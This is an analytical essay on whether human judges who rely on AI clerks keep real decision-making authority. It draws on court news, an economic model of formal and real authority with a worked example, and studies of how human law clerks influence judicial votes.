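# Human judges who rely on AI clerks, and whether judgeships reserved for humans keep real authority

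## Judges, clerks and seats reserved for humans

A reserved judgeship is a seat on a court that only a human may hold. The idea belongs to a possible future in which digital minds, AI systems that the law treats as persons, can bring lawsuits and sit as judges, and people still want some humans on the bench. In many courts, law clerks, often lawyers a year or two out of law school, do much of the research and a good part of the writing, and AI systems have begun to do the same jobs. An AI clerk is an AI system that summarises the record of a case, finds the law, recommends a result or drafts the ruling. Shlomo Klapper, whose company Learned Hand sells such a system to courts, already uses the phrase in his sales pitch. In CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), he proposes giving one to every judge and staff attorney.

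Suppose most of the judges on an appeals court are digital minds and one seat belongs to a human. The human judge is assigned a dispute between two digital minds over a contract for computing time, with a 14,000-page record. Her AI clerk has already produced a six-page summary, a recommendation to affirm and a finished opinion with citations, written in her style. She reads the summary and the opinion, finds nothing wrong with either, changes one word and signs. Legally, she has decided the appeal. But if she would also have signed an opinion to reverse, the clerk's recommendation determined the outcome.

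This court is hypothetical, since no digital mind sits as a judge today. Humans hold almost every judgeship without anyone having had to reserve it for them. Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, a Washington Post report of April 2026, found no court or vendor suggesting that software take over the judge's role. In England, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for artificial intelligence, has written that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case", according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). The nearest thing to an exception is a plan in Abu Dhabi, where an AI platform will prepare rulings under human supervision, according to Тітаренко in *Феміда на алгоритмах*. The evidence for this is fairly thin, as the source is an item on a Ukrainian technology site.

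Human judges may not remain the default everywhere. According to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*, Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, thinks people may come to accept automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially where both parties agree to automation.

### From the file to the signature

A decision passes through roughly seven stages: reading the record, finding the law, framing the issues, deliberating, choosing the result, writing the reasons and signing. In practice, judges mix up the order (a judge may have a result in mind after ten pages). They also differ a great deal in how they use their clerks, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), a guide for clerks in the US federal courts. Considering the stages separately is still useful because the assistant's opportunities to steer the case change from one to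 the next.

The clerk starts with the filings. Parties tell the facts incompletely or with a slant, so a human clerk compares the two versions and then checks both against the exhibits and sworn statements. An AI clerk can compare the versions much faster. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, told Wu that an AI tool immediately produces a chronology that takes his law clerks 30 minutes to an hour. In a hypothetical age-discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask for any statement that looks discriminatory. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, warned in *AI in Chambers* (2025) that some commercial tools struggle with large records, and he built his method around narrower tasks. Those tools can probably handle larger records now, but a judge who reads the summary instead of the record still won't know which exhibit it left out.

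The next task is legal research. A human clerk reads the relevant opinions in full, separates what each court had to decide from what it remarked in passing, works out which precedents bind this particular court, and checks that no later case has overruled them. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge who is testing Learned Hand, asks it for the controlling California authorities on a subject and follows up with narrower questions. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit, said his court gives a tool the parties' pleadings and gets back an answer on whether good law supports them. This goes beyond research, since whether the law supports a claim is often what the judge has to decide.

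The issues usually get their wording in the bench memo, a clerk's summary and analysis of a case that the judge reads before the hearing or decision. A single word can signal the clerk's conclusion. Georgetown Law's *The Bench Memorandum* (2018) gives the example of a clerk who asks whether the trial court "correctly" did something. The reader can safely guess that the memo will favour the trial court, while "incorrectly" signals the reverse. Georgetown regards this as proper because the memo ends in a recommendation anyway. However, some judges tell their clerks to express no view at all, and others want no conclusions until after oral argument.

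An AI clerk can work under either instruction, and Schlegel uses the stricter one. He first reads the briefs and the record and does some preliminary research without AI. He then prompts for a neutral memo that takes no position and lists the appellant's claimed errors verbatim. The exact wording matters because paraphrasing a claim already frames it.

Many judges then discuss the case with their clerks, and most expect the clerks to question their views. On an appeals court, the judges who heard the argument also confer, in most courts on the same day, and usually reach a tentative decision. Judges can instead use software to test their views. Schlegel asks it for the strongest argument in favour of the trial court's ruling and then for the best counterargument. Rodriguez asks it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's case and questions to put to counsel.

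A human clerk may recommend a result if the judge asks, but must faithfully carry out the judge's choice if it differs. The Federal Judicial Center also warns clerks not to skew their research toward the outcome they favour, which implies that research can steer a judge. AI clerks can suggest results too. *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes software that can help a judge reach conclusions and draft a tentative ruling modelled on samples of the judge's own writing. The three judges who described their drafting to Wu all say that they decide the outcome before using the software. That may be true, but they are describing their own thinking, and a judge who has asked the software for the weak points in the plaintiff's case cannot easily tell how much the answer influenced his decision.

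Judges gave up much of their writing long before language models existed. Molloy's law review article cites Gulati and Posner's finding that most appellate judges regard doing all their own research and writing as a thing of the past, and David Lat's defence of having clerks draft and judges edit. Before writing, a human clerk discusses the structure, rationale and result with the judge, which ties the draft to her thinking. Schlegel's prompt keeps that tie by stating the outcome and leaving a blank after "for the following reasons" for the judge to fill in. If she lets the software fill in the blank, she is agreeing to reasons it has already generated.

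Only the judge, not a human or AI clerk, can sign a draft and make it a ruling that binds the parties. Under Birss's statement, the judge must review, verify and approve every AI output in judicial work and stays accountable for it. But the signature doesn't show how long the judge spent on the case.

### How an AI clerk produces a cited draft

A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A system with document retrieval first searches a database of filings and cases for passages that match the judge's request, then adds them to the model's input. The model then writes the draft, including the citations, a piece at a time. This last step doesn't guarantee that a citation is real, because the model can produce a plausible case name, volume and page number whether or not the case exists.

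A law clerk at a federal court in Mississippi used a generative AI tool, and the court issued a temporary restraining order that cited a nonexistent appellate decision and attributed declarations to fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

Retrieval reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Wu reports a 2024 Stanford study in which the legal research tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did better than general chatbots but still made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved a good deal since, and the 2024 error rates may no longer apply. According to CalMatters, Learned Hand also checks every sentence of a draft order against its sources, but as of May 2026 the company had not published the results of its accuracy tests.

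An invented citation is in one way the least worrying mistake for a judge's independence, because anyone who looks up the case will find that it doesn't exist. The same check won't catch a draft that cites only real cases and describes them accurately, but leaves out the one that supports the opposite conclusion.

### Authority, and ways of losing it

*Formal authority* is the legal right to decide. A judge has it even when she signs whatever her clerk hands her, because, as one judge put it in the Federal Judicial Center's guide, "The commission from the President issues to me, not my law clerk".

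*Real authority* is effective control over what the court decides, whoever signs. If a judge grants bail whenever the clerk's memo recommends it and refuses whenever it does not, without looking further, the clerk has real authority over bail in that courtroom. (Economists have a formal model of how the two kinds of authority come apart.)

*Hollowing* is the loss of real authority by someone who keeps formal authority. A judge who scrutinised every draft in her first year on the bench but signs them all unread in her sixth has been hollowed out. Lord Sales describes one way this can happen. He expects that judges' critical faculties will atrophy if they leave research, analysis and writing to machines, and he thinks the larger long-run danger is that people will gradually lose the ability to know when an answer is wrong.

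The remaining terms describe the judge's own thinking, or the lack of it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, as when a judge sees a working hyperlink beside a citation and does not open the case. Lord Sales observes that the bias should grow as the machine improves, since people defer to it because it is usually right. A lawyer in Illinois gave a crude example in court in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*, he answered nearly all of Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions by reading chatbot replies off his phone, and she wrote that he showed no sign of having stopped to assess them.

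*Over-reliance* is narrower and means accepting a wrong recommendation in a case one would have decided correctly without help. A judge over-relies if she hears an appeal filed two days late because the AI clerk's memo called it timely, when she would have noticed the late filing on her own. Measuring over-reliance requires knowing both the right answer and what the judge would have done without help, and an ordinary court file contains neither.

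*Anchoring* is the pull of a first number, view or draft on a later judgment. For example, a judge who would have awarded $40,000 without a draft might award $65,000 after reading one that proposes $90,000, even though she rejects that figure. A Los Angeles judge outside the Learned Hand pilot worried in the Los Angeles Times that an AI-generated tentative ruling becomes the reference point even for a judge who rejects it. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, thinks human clerks already have this effect when they propose a result before the judge has taken a position. Both views are hunches from experienced people, and neither person had measured the effect.

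### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can observe the mixed court, so any evidence about it is really evidence about something else, and the differences matter.

The closest precedent for an AI clerk is the human law clerk. A judge works beside her own clerks and they eventually leave, so a clerk's slant affects the cases of one chambers for a year or so. A court buys an AI clerk from a company, and the same system may serve every judge there, so a slant in it would tilt all their cases the same way. Lord Sales has a similar worry about the whole British legal system, which he thinks could come to depend on AI and so on whatever biases it has from its training data.

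The mixed court would also face unusual conflicts of interest. Federal clerks have official guidance on what to do when a spouse's law firm represents a party, but an AI clerk and one of the litigants might be copies of the same model or products of the same company. Studies of present-day judges can't provide evidence about such conflicts, because none of the litigants in their courts is a digital mind.

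Today's AI tools sometimes invent cases, and the embarrassment this causes keeps at least some judges alert. A far more accurate AI clerk would give its judge fewer reasons to check its work. Today's findings may therefore understate how much future judges would defer, while overstating how many wrong results that deference would produce. This might be acceptable to a litigant who only wants the right answer, but much less so to anyone who reserved the judgeship so that a human would decide cases.

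Several kinds of evidence still bear on the question. Economic theory gives conditions under which someone with the right to decide will in practice leave the decision to a better-informed subordinate. The record of human clerks, and of judges who copied one party's draft into their own judgments, helps show how much of an assistant's wording and conclusions ends up in signed rulings. Lay judges who sit beside professional ones are probably the best available stand-in for a human who knows less law than the rest of the bench. The evidence on AI itself includes documented cases of judges using it, surveys of how many do, and official rules on what they may delegate to it. Experimenters can plant a mistake in the advice and count how many people catch it, which no court would allow in a live case. Field studies lack that control but involve real judges and defendants, though the machine advice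 in them is often a risk score rather than a finished opinion ready to sign.

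## What a human seat is for and when its holder really decides

Whether a human judge who relies on an AI clerk keeps real authority depends partly on why the judgeship was reserved for a human. Lord Briggs, of the UK Supreme Court, wants courts to identify "before it is too late" what the human elements of the legal process contribute to the rule of law, according to *AI and the Civil Justice System*, a summary of his speech by the law firm Burges Salmon.

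There are at least five possible reasons to reserve a judgeship for a human. A human judge can answer for the decision, feel for the people it affects, speak for human interests, make the ruling acceptable to the public and catch the AI's mistakes. These reasons require the judge to do different things herself, so merely signing the ruling may be enough for one and nearly useless for another.

### The argument that only the work product matters

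Law professor Volokh (2019) doubts that a good judge has to be human. *Chief Justice Robots* proposes testing software in opinion-writing competitions against human judges. It argues that if the software's opinions regularly win and engineers can protect it against hacking, people should in principle accept it as a judge, even though no human judgment lies behind the opinions. In a lecture that Axios covered in *Can judging be automated?* (2018), Volokh found it hard to say why anyone should prefer judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product".

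The test measures persuasion, which is an odd standard for a judge, and one section of his draft is titled "Why Persuasion Rather than Correctness?" The natural defence is that hard cases have no established right answer to check against, so a panel of experienced readers may be the best measure available. Human judges have never had to pass a stricter test. But a program could also win the competition by writing elegant opinions for the wrong side.

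Volokh distinguishes two versions of an AI assistant that a court might use before it ever uses an AI judge. "Judicial Staff Attorney 1.0" writes the opinion as the judge instructs, while version 2.0 proposes the result to her. The draft may look the same either way, but with version 2.0 the judge only chooses whether to disagree, instead of choosing the winner before the writing starts. If persuasive opinions are all that matters, it is hard to see why anyone should care which version she uses.

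In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq finds every possible justification for such a right inadequate, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He would have people insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. His view has some force, because a tenant who loses her home through a judge's carelessness gets little comfort from knowing the judge was human.

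Anyone who wants to keep a judgeship reserved for humans in the long run needs a reason that still holds when the software is excellent. One objection to the software is that its work is poor. *Generative Misinterpretation*, an article on using language models to interpret contracts and statutes, reports that the experimental results are brittle and arbitrary, but better models might overcome that objection.

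### What the judge would have to do herself

In Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, D Y Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, describes a judgment as an exercise of public power by someone who has taken an oath, gives reasons and remains accountable on appeal. A language model has taken no oath. On this view of accountability, the judge has to know why the case came out as it did. A judge who can only point to the draft when asked why a tenant lost can't explain the decision, even if she accepts the blame for it.

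A good reply is that judicial opinions were never personal statements. *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, imagines a ruling by a three-judge panel. The ruling binds because an authorised panel issued it with the right formalities, and it has the same force whichever judge signs it. So it makes sense that a clerk who drafted the whole opinion doesn't sign it. The post argues that scholarship is different because a scholar is more like a jazz soloist, whose audience would feel cheated if the soloist played a John Coltrane recording on a phone.

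Lawrence Lessig, also a law professor, makes a related argument about fairness. *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he points out that important people constantly have others write for them, and that everyone knows this and has learned to ignore it. He asks why ordinary people who use AI shouldn't get the same privilege, and says that if society shames them, it should also shame the powerful for using staff. *Against AI-Shaming v2* (Lessig, 2026) then turns to the rise of AI-written judicial opinions, under the greeting "Welcome Judges!" Applied to judges, the argument would be that a profession that has signed its clerks' drafts for decades can't consistently object when a judge signs a machine's draft.

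That seems right about the prose. (Someone could also be consistent by objecting to both, and Lessig's wording leaves room for this.) But neither argument covers the choice of result. The Volokh Conspiracy post says the names on an opinion belong to the people "who have the power over the message". A judge who signs whatever her AI clerk recommends doesn't have that power, so the defence of borrowed writing doesn't apply to her.

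Fellow-feeling requires more of the judge, who has to work through the case herself. Scott Schlegel, the Louisiana appeals judge who prompts AI for neutral memos, told the ABA Journal that people want "a human being struggling through the difficulties of a case", as quoted in its *Letters From Our Readers*. Chandrachud similarly says that a language model doesn't lose sleep over an innocent man in custody. A judge who reads only a six-page summary may never see the exhibit that would have troubled her.

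Fellow-feeling can also help a judge find the facts. In the biblical story, Solomon orders the disputed baby cut in half and identifies the real mother by her reaction. The test works because he knows how a mother would feel.

The usual reply is that sympathy makes judges worse. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* says people want judges to have emotional discipline, among other qualities, so that they don't rule for parties because they like them. Eric Posner of the University of Chicago has some evidence that judges fall short of this. UChicago News' *How do AI 'judges' compare to human ones?* describes an experiment in which human judges considered a war crimes case with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. The difference influenced them at the margins, while AI models ignored it and followed the law. In a second experiment, about which jurisdiction's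 law applied, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got facts or law wrong, while the models made no mistakes.

Posner doesn't treat this as clear evidence that machines would make better judges. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also reject the idea that machines must decide better because humans are flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

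*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), a philosophical paper against AI judges, cites work by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson on "role-reversible" judgment, roughly the idea that a judge should be someone who could have been in the defendant's place. A human judge could trade places with a human defendant but not with a digital mind that faces deletion of its copies. On a mixed court, this idea therefore supports a reserved human seat only when the case affects humans. In a dispute between two digital minds, it is a reason to want a digital judge.

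People might also reserve a seat on such a court so that someone raises human interests when the judges confer. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) comes closest to explaining why this could matter. It contrasts "equitable justice", which leaves room for discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice", which Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes as the routine application of standardised procedures to facts. Codified justice is older than AI, but Re and Solow-Niederman worry that AI reinforces it and changes what lawyers and the public value in a court. They expect the largest effects in areas such as criminal justice and appeals.

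To speak for human interests, the judge has to notice before the vote that one is at stake. Suppose a court must decide how quickly a landlord can clear a building. The AI clerk's memo frames the issue as the meaning of "reasonable notice" and cites six cases about server halls. The human judge might have asked how long an 80-year-old needs to move house, but nothing in the memo prompts the question. She could therefore cast her vote without considering the human interest she was there to represent.

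An obvious objection to having a judge represent humans is that judges aren't delegates. Litigants want a judge with no stake in the outcome, and a digital mind that is suing a human has good reason to distrust a judge appointed to speak for humans. A weaker version of the idea, in which the human judge contributes knowledge of human life and then votes on the law like everyone else, partly avoids this objection. That contribution could matter even when another judge on the panel writes the opinion, since the signed opinion usually reflects what all the judges could accept. However, *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* warns that dividing the work between human and AI adjudicators creates its own problems.

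Legitimacy seems to require the least of the judge. Botsford (2026) reports in *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* that Lord Reed, president of the UK Supreme Court, called AI a "public trust" issue for the courts and warned that it could threaten trust as much as populism does. If the aim is only for losing parties to accept the result, a human's presence on the bench may be enough, but only until the public finds out how little the judge does.

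Others doubt that the public will always want a human judge. Neilson (2026), in *‘Work with the grain’*, reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, urged Australian judges to embrace AI for the sake of public confidence and access to justice. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) notes that he has also suggested people may eventually become comfortable with machines deciding certain disputes. Lord Sales is open to automation where both parties agree, and Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports his view that European human rights law already lets people waive parts of the right to a fair trial if they do so knowingly and freely. Lord Sales also suggests that an AI might decide some specialist cases first, with a human court to review them.

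In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) predicts that judges will use AI-enhanced rhetoric to promote their own legitimacy, and that the public will become more cynical to avoid being fooled. If so, a losing party probably can't learn much from even a well-reasoned opinion about whether a human thought about his case.

The last reason is that a human can catch the machine's errors. This requires time, skill and a view of the case that doesn't come from the machine. Chandrachud warns that a real judgment with an invented paragraph "will pass every casual check". Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that laws that guarantee human review, such as the EU's data protection regulation, misunderstand how human judgment works alongside automated systems. Experiments are a better way than legal theory to find out whether reviewers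 catch errors.

The court's design affects how much a human judge can check. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) opens with an Estonian project in which software would decide contract claims of up to €7,000 and the loser could appeal to a human judge, who would see only the appealed cases. Crootof also considers a design in which the AI assists a human judge as a kind of career law clerk. That judge sees every case, but with the clerk's work already attached.

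### When the judge decides and when the clerk does

All five reasons, except perhaps a thin version of legitimacy, require the judge to study at least some cases herself. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole 1997) offers a way to predict how often she will. It presents an economic model of a firm in which a boss hires a subordinate to investigate possible projects and keeps the right to overrule him. If the boss knows much less than the subordinate and their aims are close enough, she does best to approve what he proposes, which leaves him with the real authority.

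To apply this to a court, let the boss be the judge, the subordinate the clerk and the project the ruling. At the start neither of them knows which ruling is best. The judge then chooses how hard to study the case. Her effort gives her a probability E of understanding it fully, and otherwise she learns nothing useful. The clerk understands it with probability e. (Real understanding comes in degrees, but all-or-nothing learning keeps the algebra short.)

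Three things can happen:

- The judge understands the case. She picks the ruling she thinks best, which is worth B to her, and the clerk's view makes no difference.
- She doesn't understand it but the clerk does. She adopts his recommendation. Congruence, written α, is the probability that he favours the ruling she would have chosen if fully informed, so his recommendation is worth αB to her on average.
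- Neither understands it, and the model scores this as zero.

In the third case, a firm drops the project. A court has to rule anyway, so we can assume the judge falls back on a default that has no particular value to her, such as affirming the decision below. This assumption is a bit harsh, since affirming is sometimes right, but it explains why a judge who knows nothing doesn't follow her own guess.

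Studying also costs her time and energy, written g(E). The cost rises faster and faster as she approaches certainty. Her payoff is therefore:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The first term covers the cases she understands. The second covers the cases she leaves to a clerk who understands them, and is discounted because he may favour a different result, while the third is her effort.

Now suppose she considers studying slightly harder. The benefit is B whenever she learns a case she would otherwise have missed. But the clerk would have given her the right result in a share αe of those cases anyway, so her net gain is only B(1 − αe). She should keep studying until the cost of a little more effort, g'(E), equals that gain:

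g'(E) = B(1 − αe)

So the judge studies less when the clerk is more capable (higher e) or more congruent (higher α), even if she is neither lazy nor biased.

Aghion and Tirole's subordinate also chooses his effort, and he tries less hard when the boss often overrules him, which gives her a reason to hold back. A young lawyer might well react that way, but a language model doesn't put less work into a memo because the judge rejected an earlier one, so the example below treats e as fixed. A judge with an AI clerk therefore loses one of the main reasons for restraint in Aghion and Tirole's model.

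### A worked example

Let B = 1 and g(E) = E²/2. Then g'(E) = E, and the rule becomes E = 1 − αe. The figures that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real judge.

If a weak clerk understands 30% of cases and favours the judge's result in 60% of those, then αe = 0.18 and E = 0.82. The judge decides 82% of cases herself. The clerk decides (1 − 0.82) × 0.3, or about 5%, and in the remaining 13% neither of them understands the case.

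If she instead has a strong clerk whom she trusts, with e = 0.98 and α = 0.95, then αe = 0.931 and E falls to 0.07. She decides 7% of cases, and the clerk decides 91%.

Finally, suppose she believes that congruence is 0.95 when it is really 0.6, perhaps because the clerk has a slant she hasn't noticed. Her effort depends on what she believes, so she still decides 7% of cases and he still decides 91%. But she would now reject 40% of his recommendations if she knew the cases, so about 36% of all cases (40% of 91%) are decided in a way she would reject.

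| | Weak clerk | Strong clerk, trust deserved | Strong clerk, trust misplaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congruence the judge believes in | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| True congruence | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Cases the judge decides | 82% | 7% | 7% |
| Cases the clerk decides | 5% | 91% | 91% |
| Cases neither understands | 13% | 2% | 2% |
| Rulings an informed judge would choose | 85% | 94% | 62% |
| Rulings against what she would choose | 2% | 5% | 36% |
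| Judge's payoff after effort | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

Misplaced trust is only part of the problem in the last column. If the judge knew that congruence was only 0.6, she would study harder and decide 41% of cases herself. About 23% of rulings would still go against what she would choose if informed, because with a clerk this capable, studying the rest wouldn't be worth the effort.

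The bottom row is also troubling. With the weak clerk, 85% of the rulings are ones an informed judge would choose. With the slanted strong clerk, this falls to 62%, yet the judge's own payoff rises from 0.52 to 0.61 because she saves so much work. The litigants get worse rulings and no benefit from the work she saves.

A heavier workload has the same effect. If studying becomes twice as hard for the judge, she does half as much of it, and even with the weak clerk she decides only 41% of cases. Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals shows how an employer can make it harder to decide independently. As AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes it, software would recommend a ruling from the hearing transcript and the documents, a human referee would review it, and the process would shrink from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees only has to sign, but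 one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the state agency then investigates the discrepancy. There may be good reasons to investigate, such as finding faults in the software, but it still makes disagreeing more trouble than agreeing.

The judge's effort also depends on whether she starts before or after the clerk reports. In the main model they work at the same time, so part of her effort guards against the clerk finding nothing. If she waits for his recommendation, she no longer needs that protection, and her rule becomes E = 1 − α. For the weak clerk, this cuts her effort from 0.82 to 0.40 in the cases where he has something to propose. Aghion and Tirole give an academic example of the danger, in which outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished thesis usually have to accept it.

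### Why sensible deference can still defeat the seat

The judge would see no failure in the middle column. She gets the ruling she would want in 94% of cases and has time to spare. If she ignored the clerk and studied everything, she would be worse off, and the litigants might be too. Someone who agrees with Volokh or Huq can accept this arrangement because the results are good.

But the payoff includes only results and effort, and most of the reasons for a human seat concern neither. A judge who understands 7% of her cases can explain only those rulings on appeal, and she has struggled with only those litigants' problems. She can raise a neglected human interest only if it arises in a case she happens to be studying.

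Even the error check works poorly. The strong, trustworthy clerk recommends the wrong result in about 5% of cases, and the judge catches about 7% of those mistakes and issues the rest under her name. Improving the clerk further doesn't improve her checking. At the limit, where αe = 1, every ruling is the one she would have chosen, but she studies no cases.

A general keeps command over officers who do exactly what she would have ordered, as long as she would notice if they stopped. A perfectly congruent clerk could be called an extension of the judge's own will on the same condition. But the judge chooses the same effort and signs the same number of recommendations in the second and third columns of the table, so her working day wouldn't change if the vendor updated the software overnight and congruence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6.

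She can still check some of the clerk's work, because she studies about seven of every 100 cases and can compare her own answers with the clerk's. If congruence is 0.95, she should expect to disagree less than once in those seven. If it is 0.6, she will disagree about three times, which should worry her. So a judge who keeps count could discover a large slant fairly quickly, provided the cases she studies are typical. If she studies only the famous ones and the slant is in debt collection, she may never find it.

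An uninformed judge can also make some use of her right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss who fears one disastrous project can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her evidence that the proposed project isn't that one. A judge could similarly refuse to sign until the clerk shows her the stamped date proving that the appeal was filed on time. This works only when she can easily verify the evidence. It protects her from particular disasters, but the clerk still chooses among the remaining results.

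### What the model leaves out

In the model, studying a case always takes the judge the same effort, however rarely she does it. In practice she would probably get slower. Lord Sales says lawyers acquire judgment by reading 50 cases and gradually learning which ones matter, or by writing a note that someone more experienced then criticizes in detail. He thinks it would be an "extraordinary situation" to insist that humans check AI-generated judgments while eliminating the training that makes them able to do so. Mukherjee and Chakrabarty (2026), in *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, raise the same concern about law schools' promise to teach students to "think" like lawyers.

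The model can account for this if studying a case takes more effort once the judge stops practising. Suppose several years with the strong clerk double that effort. The share of cases she decides herself drops from 7% to about 3%, which changes little from day to day. But if the court cancels the contract and she goes back to the weak clerk, she decides only 41% of cases, down from 82% before. A reader commenting under Legal Cheek's report calls Sales's view outdated, arguing that assessing AI output takes the same judgment as assessing any other research platform. That could be true of a lawyer who keeps assessing the output, but the judge in the example has mostly stopped.

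The boss in the model also picks her own subordinate from competing candidates. Aghion and Tirole take congruence as given, but they mention that she could raise it through recruitment, training and rules about what he may do. Judges do something like this when they hire human clerks, but a judge with an AI clerk may have to take whatever the court bought. Marvic Leonen, a justice of the Philippine Supreme Court, says the question for courts is "whether we can remain sovereign and clear" in the tools they adopt, according to the Daily Tribune's *Leonen warns against blind reliance on AI in legal practice* (2026). Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, calls judges' current AI options unsatisfactory and wants the judiciary to control its own setting for testing advanced models.

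On a mixed court, the human judge's clerk might be chosen by a digital majority or by a company whose products appear as litigants. Whoever chooses the clerk sets α and could influence hundreds of rulings without discussing a case with the judge, even though she would keep all her formal powers.

Finally, the model leaves out the possibility that a clerk changes the judge's mind with good writing. The judge in the model either learns the truth about a case or knows that she hasn't. A real judge can finish a fluent draft feeling that she understands the case when she understands only the draft. Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence* reports a lecture in which the speaker distinguished assistance from influence and worried less about crude mistakes than about "an attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis".

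This is also a problem for Volokh's test, because a competition for the most persuasive opinions would select the software that is best at producing this feeling, whether or not the opinions are right. The same problem makes E harder to interpret. A judge with the weak clerk may sincerely report that she decided 82% of her cases herself, but in some of those cases she will have read the clerk's draft first and found that she agreed.

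## What human law clerks and copied judgments show

Rosenthal and Yoon (2011) recount in *Judicial Ghostwriting* that US Supreme Court clerks started out as stenographers in the late nineteenth century, became legal assistants in the 1920s and took on work like that of a law firm's associates only from the 1950s. This history weakens a common reply to worries about AI clerks, which is that judges have always had clerks and the courts have survived. Justice Louis Brandeis, who retired in 1939, thought the public respected the justices because they were almost the only people in Washington who did their own work.

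Not everyone agrees that the change was harmless. The political scientists Artemus Ward and David Weiden call today's clerks "a permanent bureaucracy of influential legal decision makers", according to The New York Sun's *Clerks Acquire More Influence Over Supreme Court*. Researchers have since tried to measure that influence, and courts have ruled on what happens when a judge signs someone else's words.

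### Screening petitions and writing drafts

Someone who wants the Supreme Court to hear a case files a petition for certiorari. As of 2011 the Court received more than 7,000 petitions a year and looked closely at 60 to 80 cases. Until 1972 each justice's chambers reviewed every petition separately. That year most of the justices formed the "cert pool", in which their clerks divide the petitions and one clerk writes a memo on each petition for all the justices in the pool. The clerk summarises the petition and recommends whether to grant it, as the A-Mark Foundation explains in *How Much Influence Do Supreme Court Law Clerks Wield?* The average clerk's share fell from 634 petitions in 1970 to 257 in 1972.

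The Supreme Court's cert pool is the closest human precedent for an AI clerk that serves a whole court, since a clerk who misreads a petition misinforms several justices at once. The Court rarely explains why it refuses a case, so outsiders are unlikely to spot the mistake. Justices William Brennan and John Paul Stevens stayed out of the pool, and Samuel Alito left it in 2008, so their chambers could catch something the pool's clerk missed.

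Clerks also draft opinions. According to Rosenthal and Yoon, Chief Justice William Rehnquist acknowledged that his clerks wrote the first draft in nearly every case, and that the Court sometimes published it "relatively unchanged". A former clerk to Stevens, who was known for doing much of his own drafting, estimated that clerks wrote well over half of the Court's published text. Rehnquist defended the practice provided the justice keeps control of both the outcome and its explanation.

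A clerk can change a judge's decision by accident. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) retells a story about Richard Posner, later a famous appeals judge, who clerked for Justice Brennan in the early 1960s. Posner apparently misunderstood his instructions in *Sanders v. United States* and drafted an opinion for the side that the justices had voted against. Brennan and his colleagues found the draft so convincing that they changed their votes. Brennan arguably kept real authority, because he knew what he had first decided and could compare it with the draft. A judge who reads the draft before forming a view can't make that comparison.

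### Whether clerks change votes

One anecdote can't show how often this happens, and neither can a simple comparison of justices' votes with their clerks' politics. If a justice votes more conservatively in a year when she has conservative clerks, they may have persuaded her, or she may have already become more conservative and hired people who agreed with her.

Peppers and Zorn (2008), in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, collected the party leanings of 532 former clerks. After controlling for the justices' own policy preferences, they estimated that clerks' ideology affected votes about a third as much as the justices' ideology did. That would be a large effect for people a year or two out of law school. Bonica and colleagues object that the method is unreliable when a justice's views drift over time, because the drift affects both which clerks the justice hires and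 how the justice votes.

Bonica and colleagues relied on the fact that justices usually choose clerks well before the job starts. The clerks who arrive in July therefore reflect what the justice thought when she hired them, and can't reflect a later shift in her views that she didn't foresee. The researchers compared the change in the politics of a justice's clerks from one term to the next with the change in her votes over the same two terms. They measured each clerk's politics by lifetime political donations, which they found for 72% of the 1,599 clerks, and matched these to 66,209 votes cast between 1960 and 2009.

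The study found that clerks had a modest effect on justices' votes overall. A justice with her most conservative set of clerks would cast about 4% more conservative votes than with her most liberal set, or roughly two extra votes in every 100 cases. But the difference was 17% in cases that made the front page of the New York Times, 22% in those experts rated legally major, and 12% in those that divided the justices. In the remaining cases it was close to zero.

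The timing supports the view that clerks influence justices' votes. A justice's votes tracked the politics of the clerks working for her that term, but showed no clear relation to the politics of clerks who worked for her a year or two earlier or later. The comparison with later clerks is weaker because those who answered a survey had received their offers only ten months before starting, on average, so some votes in the term before they started came before the hiring decision. When the researchers kept only cases argued from January onwards, the estimates barely changed, though some became less precise.

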